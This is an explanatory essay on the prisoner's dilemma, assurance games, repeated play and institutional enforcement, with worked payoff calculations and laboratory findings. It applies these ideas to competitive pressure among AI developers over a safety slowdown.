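# The prisoner's dilemma and trust in institutions: how rivals come to cooperate, and whether AI developers can

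## The prisoner's dilemma, trust and institutions

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's decision. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The players may be people, companies or states. Game theorists first applied the problem to nuclear strategy and, by the end of the 1960s, to arms control. They have since used it to study pollution, vaccination and the general case for government (Amadae, *Prisoners of Reason*, 2015).

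Rivals sometimes cooperate in situations like this, and people often attribute this to trust, either in each other or in a court, inspector or regulator that helps enforce a deal. The payoffs determine how much difference trust can make.

### The experiment of 1950

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. They wanted a hard test for John Nash's new idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice, so they gave the game a single equilibrium that paid badly. They persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play it 100 times in a row for pennies.

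The original payoffs were uneven. In each round, mutual cooperation paid one player half a cent and the other a full cent, while mutual defection paid the first nothing and the second half a cent. If both had defected throughout, as equilibrium theory predicted, they would have earned nothing and $0.50. Steady cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, according to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a student project page at Stanford University, reports that the player with the lower payoffs cooperated 68 times and the other 78 times. These counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds. The player with the lower payoffs kept defecting out of annoyance at the smaller share, and the partner retaliated on the next move, noting in a log that the other was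 "a shady character". Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. One defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium idea. In his published account, *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. Nash wrote to them objecting that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has done. Later theorists agreed with Nash. Repetition gives a player a reason to cooperate that is absent from a single round, which is the dilemma in its strict form.

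A few months later, Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, had to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, and made up a story about two arrested men. The economist Rasmusen (2005), who had written to Tucker to settle the game's origin, dates Tucker's handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In Amadae's version of the story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells and invite each to confess. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten years. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve five years each. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and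 confessing counts as defecting.

### Why each player defects

Numbers make the argument easier to follow. In the table below each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (4). R, the reward, is the payoff from mutual cooperation (3). P, the punishment, is the payoff from mutual defection (2). S, the "sucker's" payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

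If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A does not know what B will do, but defecting gives A more in either case. Game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and receive 2, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can gain 1 by switching. If only one cooperates, that player can gain 2 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player an average of 2, the midpoint of 4 and 0, which is less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

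The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to conclude that defecting is best. This reasoning assumes that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. A prisoner who would feel ashamed of betraying a friend has a lower T than the prison sentence alone suggests, and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Amadae objects that the standard treatment leaves out promises, principle and solidarity as reasons for acting. This objection has most force against careless applications, where an analyst counts only money or years in prison as payoffs.

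### Greed, fear and what trust can do

The two halves of the dominance argument correspond to two motives for defecting. A player who expects the other to cooperate may defect out of *greed*, because T exceeds R. A player who expects the other to defect may defect out of *fear*, because P exceeds S. With the payoffs above, defecting gains the player 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Real players respond to the size of these gaps, even though the logic of dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) compared behaviour in four one-shot games and found that the payoff differences linked to fear and greed were important predictors of people's choices. People who had earlier coordinated successfully in a different game were also more likely to cooperate. Gächter and co-authors also varied the payoffs and found that the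 most robust influence was a third gap, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R minus P). People cooperated more when this gap was larger.

Trust acts on fear. Trust in others can be written as a probability, p, that a player gives to the other party cooperating. A player who cooperates then expects 3p, since the payoff is 3 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise. A player who defects expects 4p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + 2p. Defecting is therefore ahead by 2 − p. For someone with no trust at all the lead is 2, and for someone certain of the other's cooperation it is 1. In general the lead is

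p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S),

and because both differences are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, no value of p brings it to zero.

In the one-shot game, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate still does best by defecting, because complete trust removes the fear but not the greed. Popular accounts often attribute the prisoners' betrayal to a lack of trust, which is a mistake for this version of the game. Amadae illustrates the point with an imaginary prisoner, the "Assurance Seeker", who would stay silent if sure of the accomplice and confesses only for fear of serving ten years alone. Many people recognise themselves in that reasoning, but a prisoner who reasons this way values mutual cooperation (R) above defecting on a cooperator (T), and so is playing a different game.

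That other game is the *assurance game*, or stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Changing only T in the table above, from 4 to 2, produces an assurance game. It has two equilibria, mutual cooperation at 3 each and mutual defection at 2 each, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The next table shows a player's expected payoff at different levels of trust.

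| Trust in the other (p) | Cooperating | Defecting, prisoner's dilemma (T = 4) | Defecting, assurance game (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has the higher payoff in every row. In the assurance game, cooperating becomes the better choice once p exceeds two thirds. This threshold is high enough that a player who knows nothing about the other and puts p at one half should still defect, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and cooperation requires less trust when a lone cooperator has less to lose.

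Which of the two games people face depends partly on their own preferences. EconPort's *Experimental tests of the indirect evolutionary approach* describes a one-shot experiment by T. K. Ahn, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker in which 136 people played a prisoner's dilemma for money and then ranked the outcomes. Forty per cent ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator, although exploiting paid substantially more, and another 27 per cent were indifferent between the two. For the first group, the game was in effect an assurance game, and trust in their partners could have led them to cooperate. The 40 per cent figure may be somewhat high, because the players ranked the outcomes after choosing and learning what their partners had done, and some may have adjusted their rankings to fit. Still, it helps explain why many people practise *conditional cooperation*, meaning they cooperate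 if, and as long as, others do.

A conditional cooperator's choice also depends on the other player's preferences. If A would return cooperation but B would exploit it, B defects whatever A does, and A, knowing this, defects too. One player with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma is therefore enough to produce mutual defection. If A only suspects that B has those preferences, p falls and may drop below the threshold.

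### More than two players

Most problems that people describe as prisoner's dilemmas involve groups. Economists study these problems with the *public-goods game*. Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who put in nothing.

A player who contributes one token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, but the four players together receive 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider among three full contributors keeps 20 and receives 24 from the fund, for a total of 44, while the contributors get 24 each. A lone contributor ends with 8. These four results (44, 32, 20 and 8) rank in the same order as T, R, P and S.

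In this game greed and fear are exactly equal. Contributing everything costs a player 12 tokens whether or not the other three contribute, so trusting them does not reduce the loss. The loss is greater in a larger group with the same total return of 1.6. With eight players, each token returns only 0.2 to the person who gave it. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, reports that in many published experiments people begin by contributing and free riding takes over after several rounds.

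Trust can work against cooperation on a shared pasture. In a 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who each add cattle to common land because each keeps the income from an extra cow but shares the damage with everyone. The more the other herders hold back, the better the grass and the more an extra cow earns, so a herder who trusts them to hold back has more to gain from cheating them.

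### Institutions, and trust in them

Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage pastures, fisheries and water, thought this conclusion came from the model. In her Nobel lecture, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), she complained that analysts had treated people in such dilemmas as always trapped, "without capabilities to change the structure themselves". The prisoners cannot change their payoffs because the police have locked them in separate cells, but herders, merchants and governments can talk to each other, make rules and appoint someone to apply them.

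An *institution* here is a set of rules, with a body or practice that applies them, that changes what the parties know or the payoffs of their choices. Examples include a court, a treaty with an inspectorate, and an informal custom among traders of shunning anyone who cheats. An institution that only provides information can raise p, which is enough to help players in an assurance game but does not remove greed in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the institution has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty that pushes T below R.

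A penalty deters a player only if the player expects it to be imposed. *Trust in the institution*, written τ (tau), is the probability a player assigns to the institution penalising a breach it has detected. The definition keeps detection separate because inspectors may be very good at finding breaches while the body they report to lacks the money, resolve or political backing to act on them. A player who expects this has a low τ however good the inspectors are.

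A player can trust others without trusting the institution, or the reverse. Two old business partners may rely on each other and think the local court useless. Strangers may think badly of each other and still trade, because both expect the court to act. But the two beliefs affect each other. If A thinks that B expects to be penalized for a breach, A has a reason to expect B to keep the rules, so A's p depends partly on A's guess about B's τ. If A trusts the institution but thinks nobody else does, the institution gives A little reason to count on the others.

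AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now describe their own position in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma without qualification, but strictly the term fits only a developer that would use its rivals' restraint to pull ahead. Trust alone would not make such a developer slow down. One that would slow down if its rivals did is in an assurance game, where enough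 trust would lead it to cooperate. Public statements are poor evidence of which kind a developer is, because both kinds have reason to say they would slow down if everyone else did.

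## What theory says an institution must do

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust in the other player makes cooperation the better choice. This changes if the same players expect to meet again, or if an outsider penalises defection. For both cases, game theorists have worked out how patient the players must be, how quickly someone must discover a breach, and how much trust each player still needs.

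### Repeated play

Suppose A and B play the game repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0) and no set last round. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ now, and the same payoff in the round after that is worth 3δ². A low δ may reflect impatience, or doubt that there will be a next round. If the game has a one in ten chance of ending after each round, δ cannot be above 0.9.

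Game theorists call the harshest response to a defection *grim trigger*. A player who uses it cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Against such a player, A can cooperate throughout and receive 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Or A can defect now, receive 4, and get 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

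3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. For other payoffs the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Defecting gains A 1 in the first round and costs A 1 in every round after it. At δ = 0.5 those later losses are worth 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to exactly 1.

The threat is also credible. Once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate, so a player who has threatened to defect forever has no reason to relent. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if every threat in it is credible in this sense.

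The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100 of 100, so both defect then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in round 99, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players do not follow it that far. The two men in the RAND experiment of 1950 were still cooperating two rounds before the end. An agreement with a fixed expiry date has the same weakness, and so does one between rivals who expect one of them to win outright and no longer need the other.

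### How much trust repetition requires

The condition δ ≥ 0.5 applies to a player who is certain that the other uses grim trigger, but A may well be unsure. Economists call this doubt about the other's plan *strategic uncertainty*. The simplest way to model it is to suppose that B uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The next table shows A's total gain or loss compared with mutual defection in every round.

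| | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 1/(1 − δ) | −2 |
| **A always defects** | 2 | 0 |

If both use grim trigger, A gets 1 more than the mutual-defection payoff in every round. If only A does, A loses 2 in the first round and then defects as well. If only B does, A gains 2 in the first round and nothing later. Write G for the advantage of grim trigger over constant defection when B uses grim trigger, so that

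G = (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P).

Grim trigger is then A's better plan when

p ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + G].

With the running payoffs, this condition becomes p ≥ 2(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5, A must be certain of B (p = 1). The trust required falls to 0.5 at δ = 0.75 and to 0.2 at δ = 0.9. Repetition has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the players choose between long-term plans and trust can determine whether they cooperate.

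The grim-trigger condition does not include S, the payoff of a lone cooperator, but S matters as soon as a player doubts that the other will cooperate. If S were −2 instead of 0, a player with δ = 0.9 would need a p of one third instead of 0.2. This is a reason to prefer the second condition as a guide to behaviour. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) surveys the experimental literature for ways to predict when players will cooperate, and this trust threshold is one of the measures it uses. It also identifies the value of δ at which a player who thinks the two plans equally likely should cooperate. In the running example that value is 0.75, well above the 0.5 at which cooperation first becomes possible.

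### When a breach takes time to find

In the calculations so far, B sees A's defection at the end of the round. Many breaches are harder to see. Suppose B discovers a defection only after k rounds, and A collects T in each of them. A then gains 1 in each of the first k rounds and loses 1 in every round after that, and cooperation requires

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9 the longest tolerable delay is six rounds, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At δ = 0.75 the limit is two rounds.

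These limits again apply to a player with no doubts. Slow detection also increases the loss from misplaced trust, because a cooperator who has met a constant defector now loses 2 in each of k rounds instead of in only one. If both sides detect breaches equally slowly, the trust needed rises to 2(1 − δᵏ). The table gives the result for δ = 0.9.

| Rounds before the other side sees a breach (k) | Trust needed (p) |
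|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.94 |
| 7 | No level is enough |

An inspectorate that finds breaches in two rounds instead of four therefore lowers the trust needed from 0.69 to 0.38. It needs no power to fine anyone, because the other side will punish the breach once told of it. Players who do not trust each other much gain the most from fast inspection. The effect depends on how much of the relationship's value a potential cheater thinks will remain when the cheating is discovered, not on how long a round lasts.

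### Too many equilibria

Grim trigger is one way to support one outcome. The *folk theorem*, which circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it, shows which other outcomes players can support. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives a modern version. A player in the running example can always secure 2 per round by defecting. If the players are patient enough and see everything that happens, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them an average of more than 2 per round can be an equilibrium.

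Steady cooperation at 3 each is one such pattern. In another, B always cooperates while A defects in three rounds out of every ten, so A averages 3.3 and B averages 2.1. B is being exploited but accepts it because the alternative is permanent mutual defection at 2 each. That is an equilibrium too, however patient the players are, because neither can gain by cooperating alone.

So patience makes cooperation possible without making it likely. The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who proved a general form of the theorem, found the theory "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote both remarks and criticise the common practice of assuming that players will reach a cooperative equilibrium whenever one exists.

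Wolitzky discusses a related complaint by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, that the theory has a "missing choreographer". Even players who all want a good equilibrium need some way of settling on the same one. An institution can provide this by announcing what counts as a breach and when one has happened. Wolitzky describes a model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast in which a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to short-change one of them. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller too little to deter this, but a boycott by both would be enough. However, neither buyer knows how the seller treated the other, and they cannot talk. Hadfield and Weingast add a body that collects the buyers' reports and publishes a ruling. If its rulings are accurate enough, both buyers can act on them and the seller stays honest. The body fines nobody, and its power comes entirely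 from the buyers' belief that both of them will follow the ruling. Economists have modelled the private judges of medieval trade fairs in a similar way.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Grim trigger works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose each attempt to cooperate has a 1 per cent chance of coming out as a defection. Two players using grim trigger will then more likely than not have stopped cooperating by round 35, and they will never start again.

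A much shorter punishment can also deter a breach. If both players defect for two rounds after a breach and then return to cooperation, the player who breached gains 1 and then loses δ + δ². That loss is 1.31 at δ = 0.75 and 1.71 at δ = 0.9, so two rounds are enough in either case. One round is never enough, because the loss is only δ, which is less than 1. Less patient players need longer punishments, and at δ = 0.5 only a permanent one deters them.

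Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments to look for good strategies in the repeated game. He invited people to submit programs that would play each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and each match lasted 200 rounds. The second had 63 programs and matches of several lengths, which the entrants did not know in advance. *Tit for tat*, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod attributed its success to its "being nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear", where "nice" means never defecting first.

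Later researchers found more support for niceness than for tit for tat itself. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving program code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which behaves much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation, won another 31 per cent. The field suited both programs because entrants had seen the results of the first tournament, many had written programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat, and three quarters of all moves were cooperative.

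In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reused the scores from the first tournament but split the programs into three groups of five, whose winners met in a final. Tit for tat won in only 11 per cent of the 756,756 possible groupings, but the eight nice programs together won in 99.7 per cent. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* used a wider field of 176 strategies, and tit for tat did not win a single tournament.

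Tit for tat's main weakness is mistakes. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. If A and B both play tit for tat and A defects once by accident, B copies the defection in the next round, A copies B in the one after, and they keep taking turns defecting. With the running payoffs, each averages 2, no better than in permanent conflict, until another accident changes the pattern. Over a very long match with occasional errors, the two players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25. Players can avoid much of this loss by sometimes letting a defection pass. They can also let an institution find out whether a defection was an accident before anyone retaliates.

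### A penalty from outside

An outside enforcer can change the payoffs directly, even if the players don't expect to meet again. Suppose defecting carries an expected penalty of e. Defecting then yields 4 − e against a cooperator and 2 − e against a defector, while the payoffs for cooperating stay at 3 and 0. The calculation that follows uses the running example's payoffs as an illustration and is not a result from the literature.

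| Expected penalty (e) | Type of game | When cooperating is better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| Between 1 and 2 | Assurance game | When p ≥ 2 − e |
| Above 2 | Cooperation dominates | Always |

A penalty of 1 is enough to cancel greed, but canceling fear takes a penalty of 2. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, a player no longer gains by cheating an honest partner but still does worse by being honest when the partner cheats.

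Leonid Hurwicz, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on the design of institutions, made a similar distinction in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He first defines successful enforcement as making every illegal choice worse than some legal one, which matches a penalty above 2. He then notes that a normally law-abiding person may not find it worthwhile to obey rules that everyone else is breaking, and he thinks a weaker definition is more reasonable. The middle row of the table is an example of weaker enforcement, which works only for players who expect others to comply.

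The expected penalty depends on the size of the fine, the chance of detection and the player's trust in the institution, τ. Take a fine of 4 and a detection rate of one half. The expected penalty is then 4 × 0.5 × τ, or 2τ, and cooperating is the better choice when

p ≥ 2 − 2τ.

Trust in the institution can now substitute for trust in the other player. Each extra 0.1 of τ lowers the p that a player needs by 0.2. A player who is sure that the institution will act needs no trust in the other player. At a τ of 0.75, a p of 0.5 is enough. If τ is below 0.5, no amount of trust in the other player is enough, because the expected penalty is less than 1 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

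The same condition shows how much A's guess about B's τ can matter. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B takes the enforcer seriously enough to cooperate, so A's p is 0.7. A will then cooperate only if A's own τ is at least 0.65. If rumours that the enforcer is weak reduce p to 0.4, the required τ rises to 0.8. The rumours can therefore stop A from cooperating even if A does not believe them, as long as A thinks B might.

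Enforcers also make mistakes. If this one wrongly fines cooperators 10 per cent of the time, cooperators lose an average of 0.4 per round, and the condition becomes p ≥ 2.4 − 2τ.

| Trust in the institution (τ) | Trust in others needed, accurate enforcer | Trust in others needed, 10 per cent wrongful fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | No level is enough |
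| 0.6 | 0.8 | No level is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The lowest useful level of τ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and even someone with complete faith in the enforcer's resolve now needs some trust in the other player. The payoff from mutual cooperation also falls from 3 to 2.6. If the enforcer wrongly fined a quarter of cooperators, that payoff would fall to 2, the same as the players would get if they had no enforcer and both defected.

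Larger fines are an unreliable remedy for low trust, even though doubling the fine has the same effect on paper as doubling the detection rate. An enforcer may be more reluctant to impose a ruinous fine than a moderate one, and players who expect this will lower their τ. Larger fines also increase the penalty for cooperators who are fined by mistake. A player with a τ below 0.2 thinks the enforcer fines fewer than 10 per cent of defectors, because it detects only half of them and lets most of those go. This player thinks cooperators are more likely to be fined than defectors, so a larger fine makes cooperating less attractive.

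Weak enforcement can still help players who expect to meet again. A τ of 0.3 implies an expected penalty of 0.6, which changes nothing in a single round. In the repeated game at δ = 0.75, the same penalty reduces the trust needed for grim trigger from 0.5 to 0.24, provided the enforcer keeps fining defectors for as long as they defect. The penalty lowers both sides' payoffs in a lasting breakdown, so each has more reason to avoid a breakdown and less reason to fear that the other will start one.

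### Finding the culprit

Two players always know who broke the agreement, but members of a larger group may not. Wolitzky shows that group size alone doesn't prevent cooperation. If everyone sees what everyone else does, the members of a group of a thousand need no more patience than the members of a group of three. In practice, members often see only a total, such as the level of pollution in a shared lake, and one member's conduct barely changes it.

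A group that sees only its members' combined results could punish everyone when those results are bad. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that when each member's conduct includes some random error, this works only if the members are extremely patient, and the patience required grows almost exponentially with the size of the group. Cooperation is far easier to support when the group has separate information about each member, so an institution for a large group has to trace breaches to the member responsible.

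A list of who defected may still mislead, because players using tit for tat or grim trigger defect to punish, and a bare record makes them look like cheats. Wolitzky reviews models of large populations in which strangers meet once and each sees only the other's past actions. If greed exceeds fear (T − R > P − S), such records cannot robustly support cooperation. In games like the running example, where fear exceeds greed, they can do so only under further conditions. Adding what the other party did in each encounter largely solves the problem, because players can then tell retaliation from an unprovoked breach.

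### Who pays for enforcement

Whoever punishes a breach usually has to give something up. Suppose one of four parties to an agreement breaks it. Imposing a sanction that would bring the offender back into line means giving up 3, and renewed compliance is worth 2 to each of the other three. Together the three would give up 3 and gain 6, but a party that acted alone would give up 3 and gain only 2. Each would most like the other two to impose the sanction and bear the loss. Theorists call this the *second-order problem*: someone has to enforce a rule against free riding, and the parties are tempted to free ride on that enforcement. They can agree to punish anyone who fails to punish, but somebody then has to enforce that rule too.

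A specialist appointed to punish defectors also needs a reason to do so. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated prisoner's dilemma among producers, with one enforcer who can harm a defector but loses something by doing so. The enforcer benefits when the producers cooperate, for example because their output pays its salary. The producers cooperate because they fear punishment. If the enforcer lets a breach go unpunished, they stop trusting it and stop cooperating, so it loses that income.

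Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that it can backfire to punish offenders with both a fine from the enforcer and a withdrawal of cooperation by everyone else. Suppose an enforcer with δ = 0.9 earns 1 in every round of cooperation. Its future income is worth 9, so it would spend up to 9 on a punishment to keep that income. If the producers also stopped cooperating for three rounds after every breach, its future income would be worth only 6.6, and it would spend at most that much. When enforcers have an effective means of punishment, the best arrangement in the model is a single harsh penalty followed by an immediate return to cooperation. When the means are weaker, producers do better if they also apply pressure themselves, for instance by temporarily excluding the offender from the benefits.

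This arrangement also copes better with accidents than grim trigger. A producer's slip leads to one penalty, and cooperation collapses only if the enforcer then fails to respond.

### Who guards the enforcer

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and Hurwicz took the question as the title of his lecture. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz gives several ways to end it. Three guards can form a circle, each watching the next. Voters can remove a minister who fails to supervise corrupt inspectors. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their superiors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that advanced their own careers. Hurwicz also thinks that some officials are simply honest, and that well-run societies try to put them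 in charge.

The circle works only if the three guards do not agree to look away together, and nothing in the arrangement prevents them from doing so. Voters are harder to bring into a conspiracy, but they have to know what the inspectors did. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model, the producers see every punishment the enforcer carries out or fails to carry out. If they could not, the enforcer could neglect its work without losing their trust, so they would have no good reason to trust it. An institution that wants a high τ therefore has to act where the parties can see it, even when secrecy would be more convenient.

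Some parties may be too powerful to punish. A party that thinks itself immune has a τ near zero, and the others, knowing this, have less reason to expect it to cooperate, so immunity can be a disadvantage even to those who have it. Wolitzky describes a later model, also his and Acemoglu's, in which an elite is partly above the law. Members of the elite can gain by giving up some of this privilege, because ordinary people then find their promises more believable and cooperate more. The gain is smaller where the state can already punish ordinary people severely, since they cooperate anyway. By this logic, the strongest parties have most reason to accept an enforcer when they need effort that they cannot already compel from others.

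### The limits of the theory

Each of these results shows which choice is better under given payoffs and beliefs. Theorists can calculate the p that a player needs but not the p that the player has, and the same is true of τ. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, people who believe in the enforcer cooperate, which gives the enforcer an income to protect and a reason to act. If people do not believe in it, they withhold cooperation, and the enforcer has no reason to spend anything on punishment. Because each belief leads to the behavior that confirms it, two societies with the same laws, fines and inspectors could end up with quite different levels of trust. The model cannot show how to move from the worse state to the better one.

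The thresholds are also only as accurate as the payoffs used to calculate them. If T were 5 instead of 4, grim trigger would require a δ of 0.67 instead of 0.5, and an outside penalty would have to exceed 2 before it changed anyone's choice. In real disputes, an analyst rarely knows T to within a quarter of its value. The directions of the effects are more reliable than the exact thresholds, and experimenters can test these directions in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs. Cooperation should become more common as the chance of another round rises, and less common when a lone cooperator has more to lose. A fine should have little effect, whatever its size, if people do not expect it to be imposed.

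## Laboratory experiments with repetition, punishment and a choice of rules

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs, the chance of another round and the size of a fine, and see what people choose. The participants are usually students, who play anonymously on computers and keep the money they earn. These experiments can test whether patience leads to cooperation when players have little trust, and whether people will pay to enforce a rule.

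### Repetition and the trust threshold

No experiment can go on forever, so since 1978 experimenters have used a random ending. After each round the computer continues the game with a fixed probability. The players know this probability, which serves as the discount factor δ. A match is one game played this way, from its first round to its last.

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced this method, found only a modest effect. When they raised the chance of another round from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent. Their participants played a single match under each condition, against a programmed opponent. In more recent experiments, people play many matches and can learn from them. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 of these studies, with 2,415 participants, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 157,170 choices. They used the data to estimate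 how often people would have cooperated under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs if they had gained experience.

| Estimated first-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The chance of another round raises the cooperation rate by 14 percentage points in the first match and by 61 in the fifteenth. People seem to start with similar habits in every condition and then learn whether cooperation benefits them.

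In the pooled data, both conditions from the theory help predict cooperation, but many players defected even when the conditions held. By the seventh match, 14 per cent of players cooperated in games where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, against 49 per cent where it was high enough. The trust threshold is a slightly better predictor. 16 per cent cooperated where a player needed a p of more than one half to make cooperating worthwhile, and 56 per cent where one half or less was enough.

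Two of the 32 combinations show why trust matters as well as patience. In one, δ was 0.875 and a player needed a p of only 0.05. By the seventh match, 86 per cent of players were cooperating. The other used the running example's payoffs in different units, except that S, the payoff to a lone cooperator, was equivalent to −6 instead of 0. At a δ of 0.75, cooperation was still an equilibrium, but it required a p of 0.8, and very few people cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it needs very little trust. Many people still defect when the required p is just below one half.

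Players also learn how much to trust. Someone whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next match, although the next partner was usually a different person. A previous match of 15 rounds instead of five added another six points, though neither experience changed the payoffs. In a group near the threshold, a few early encounters could therefore determine whether cooperation spreads or dies out.

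The players retaliated too, as the theory requires. Constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together described most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers had identified strategies. In almost all of these treatments, few players cooperated regardless of what the other player did.

### Paying to punish

In larger groups, a player who defects in response to a free rider also hurts the cooperators. Experimenters have therefore studied punishments aimed at one person, mostly in the public-goods game described earlier, in which four players have 20 tokens each.

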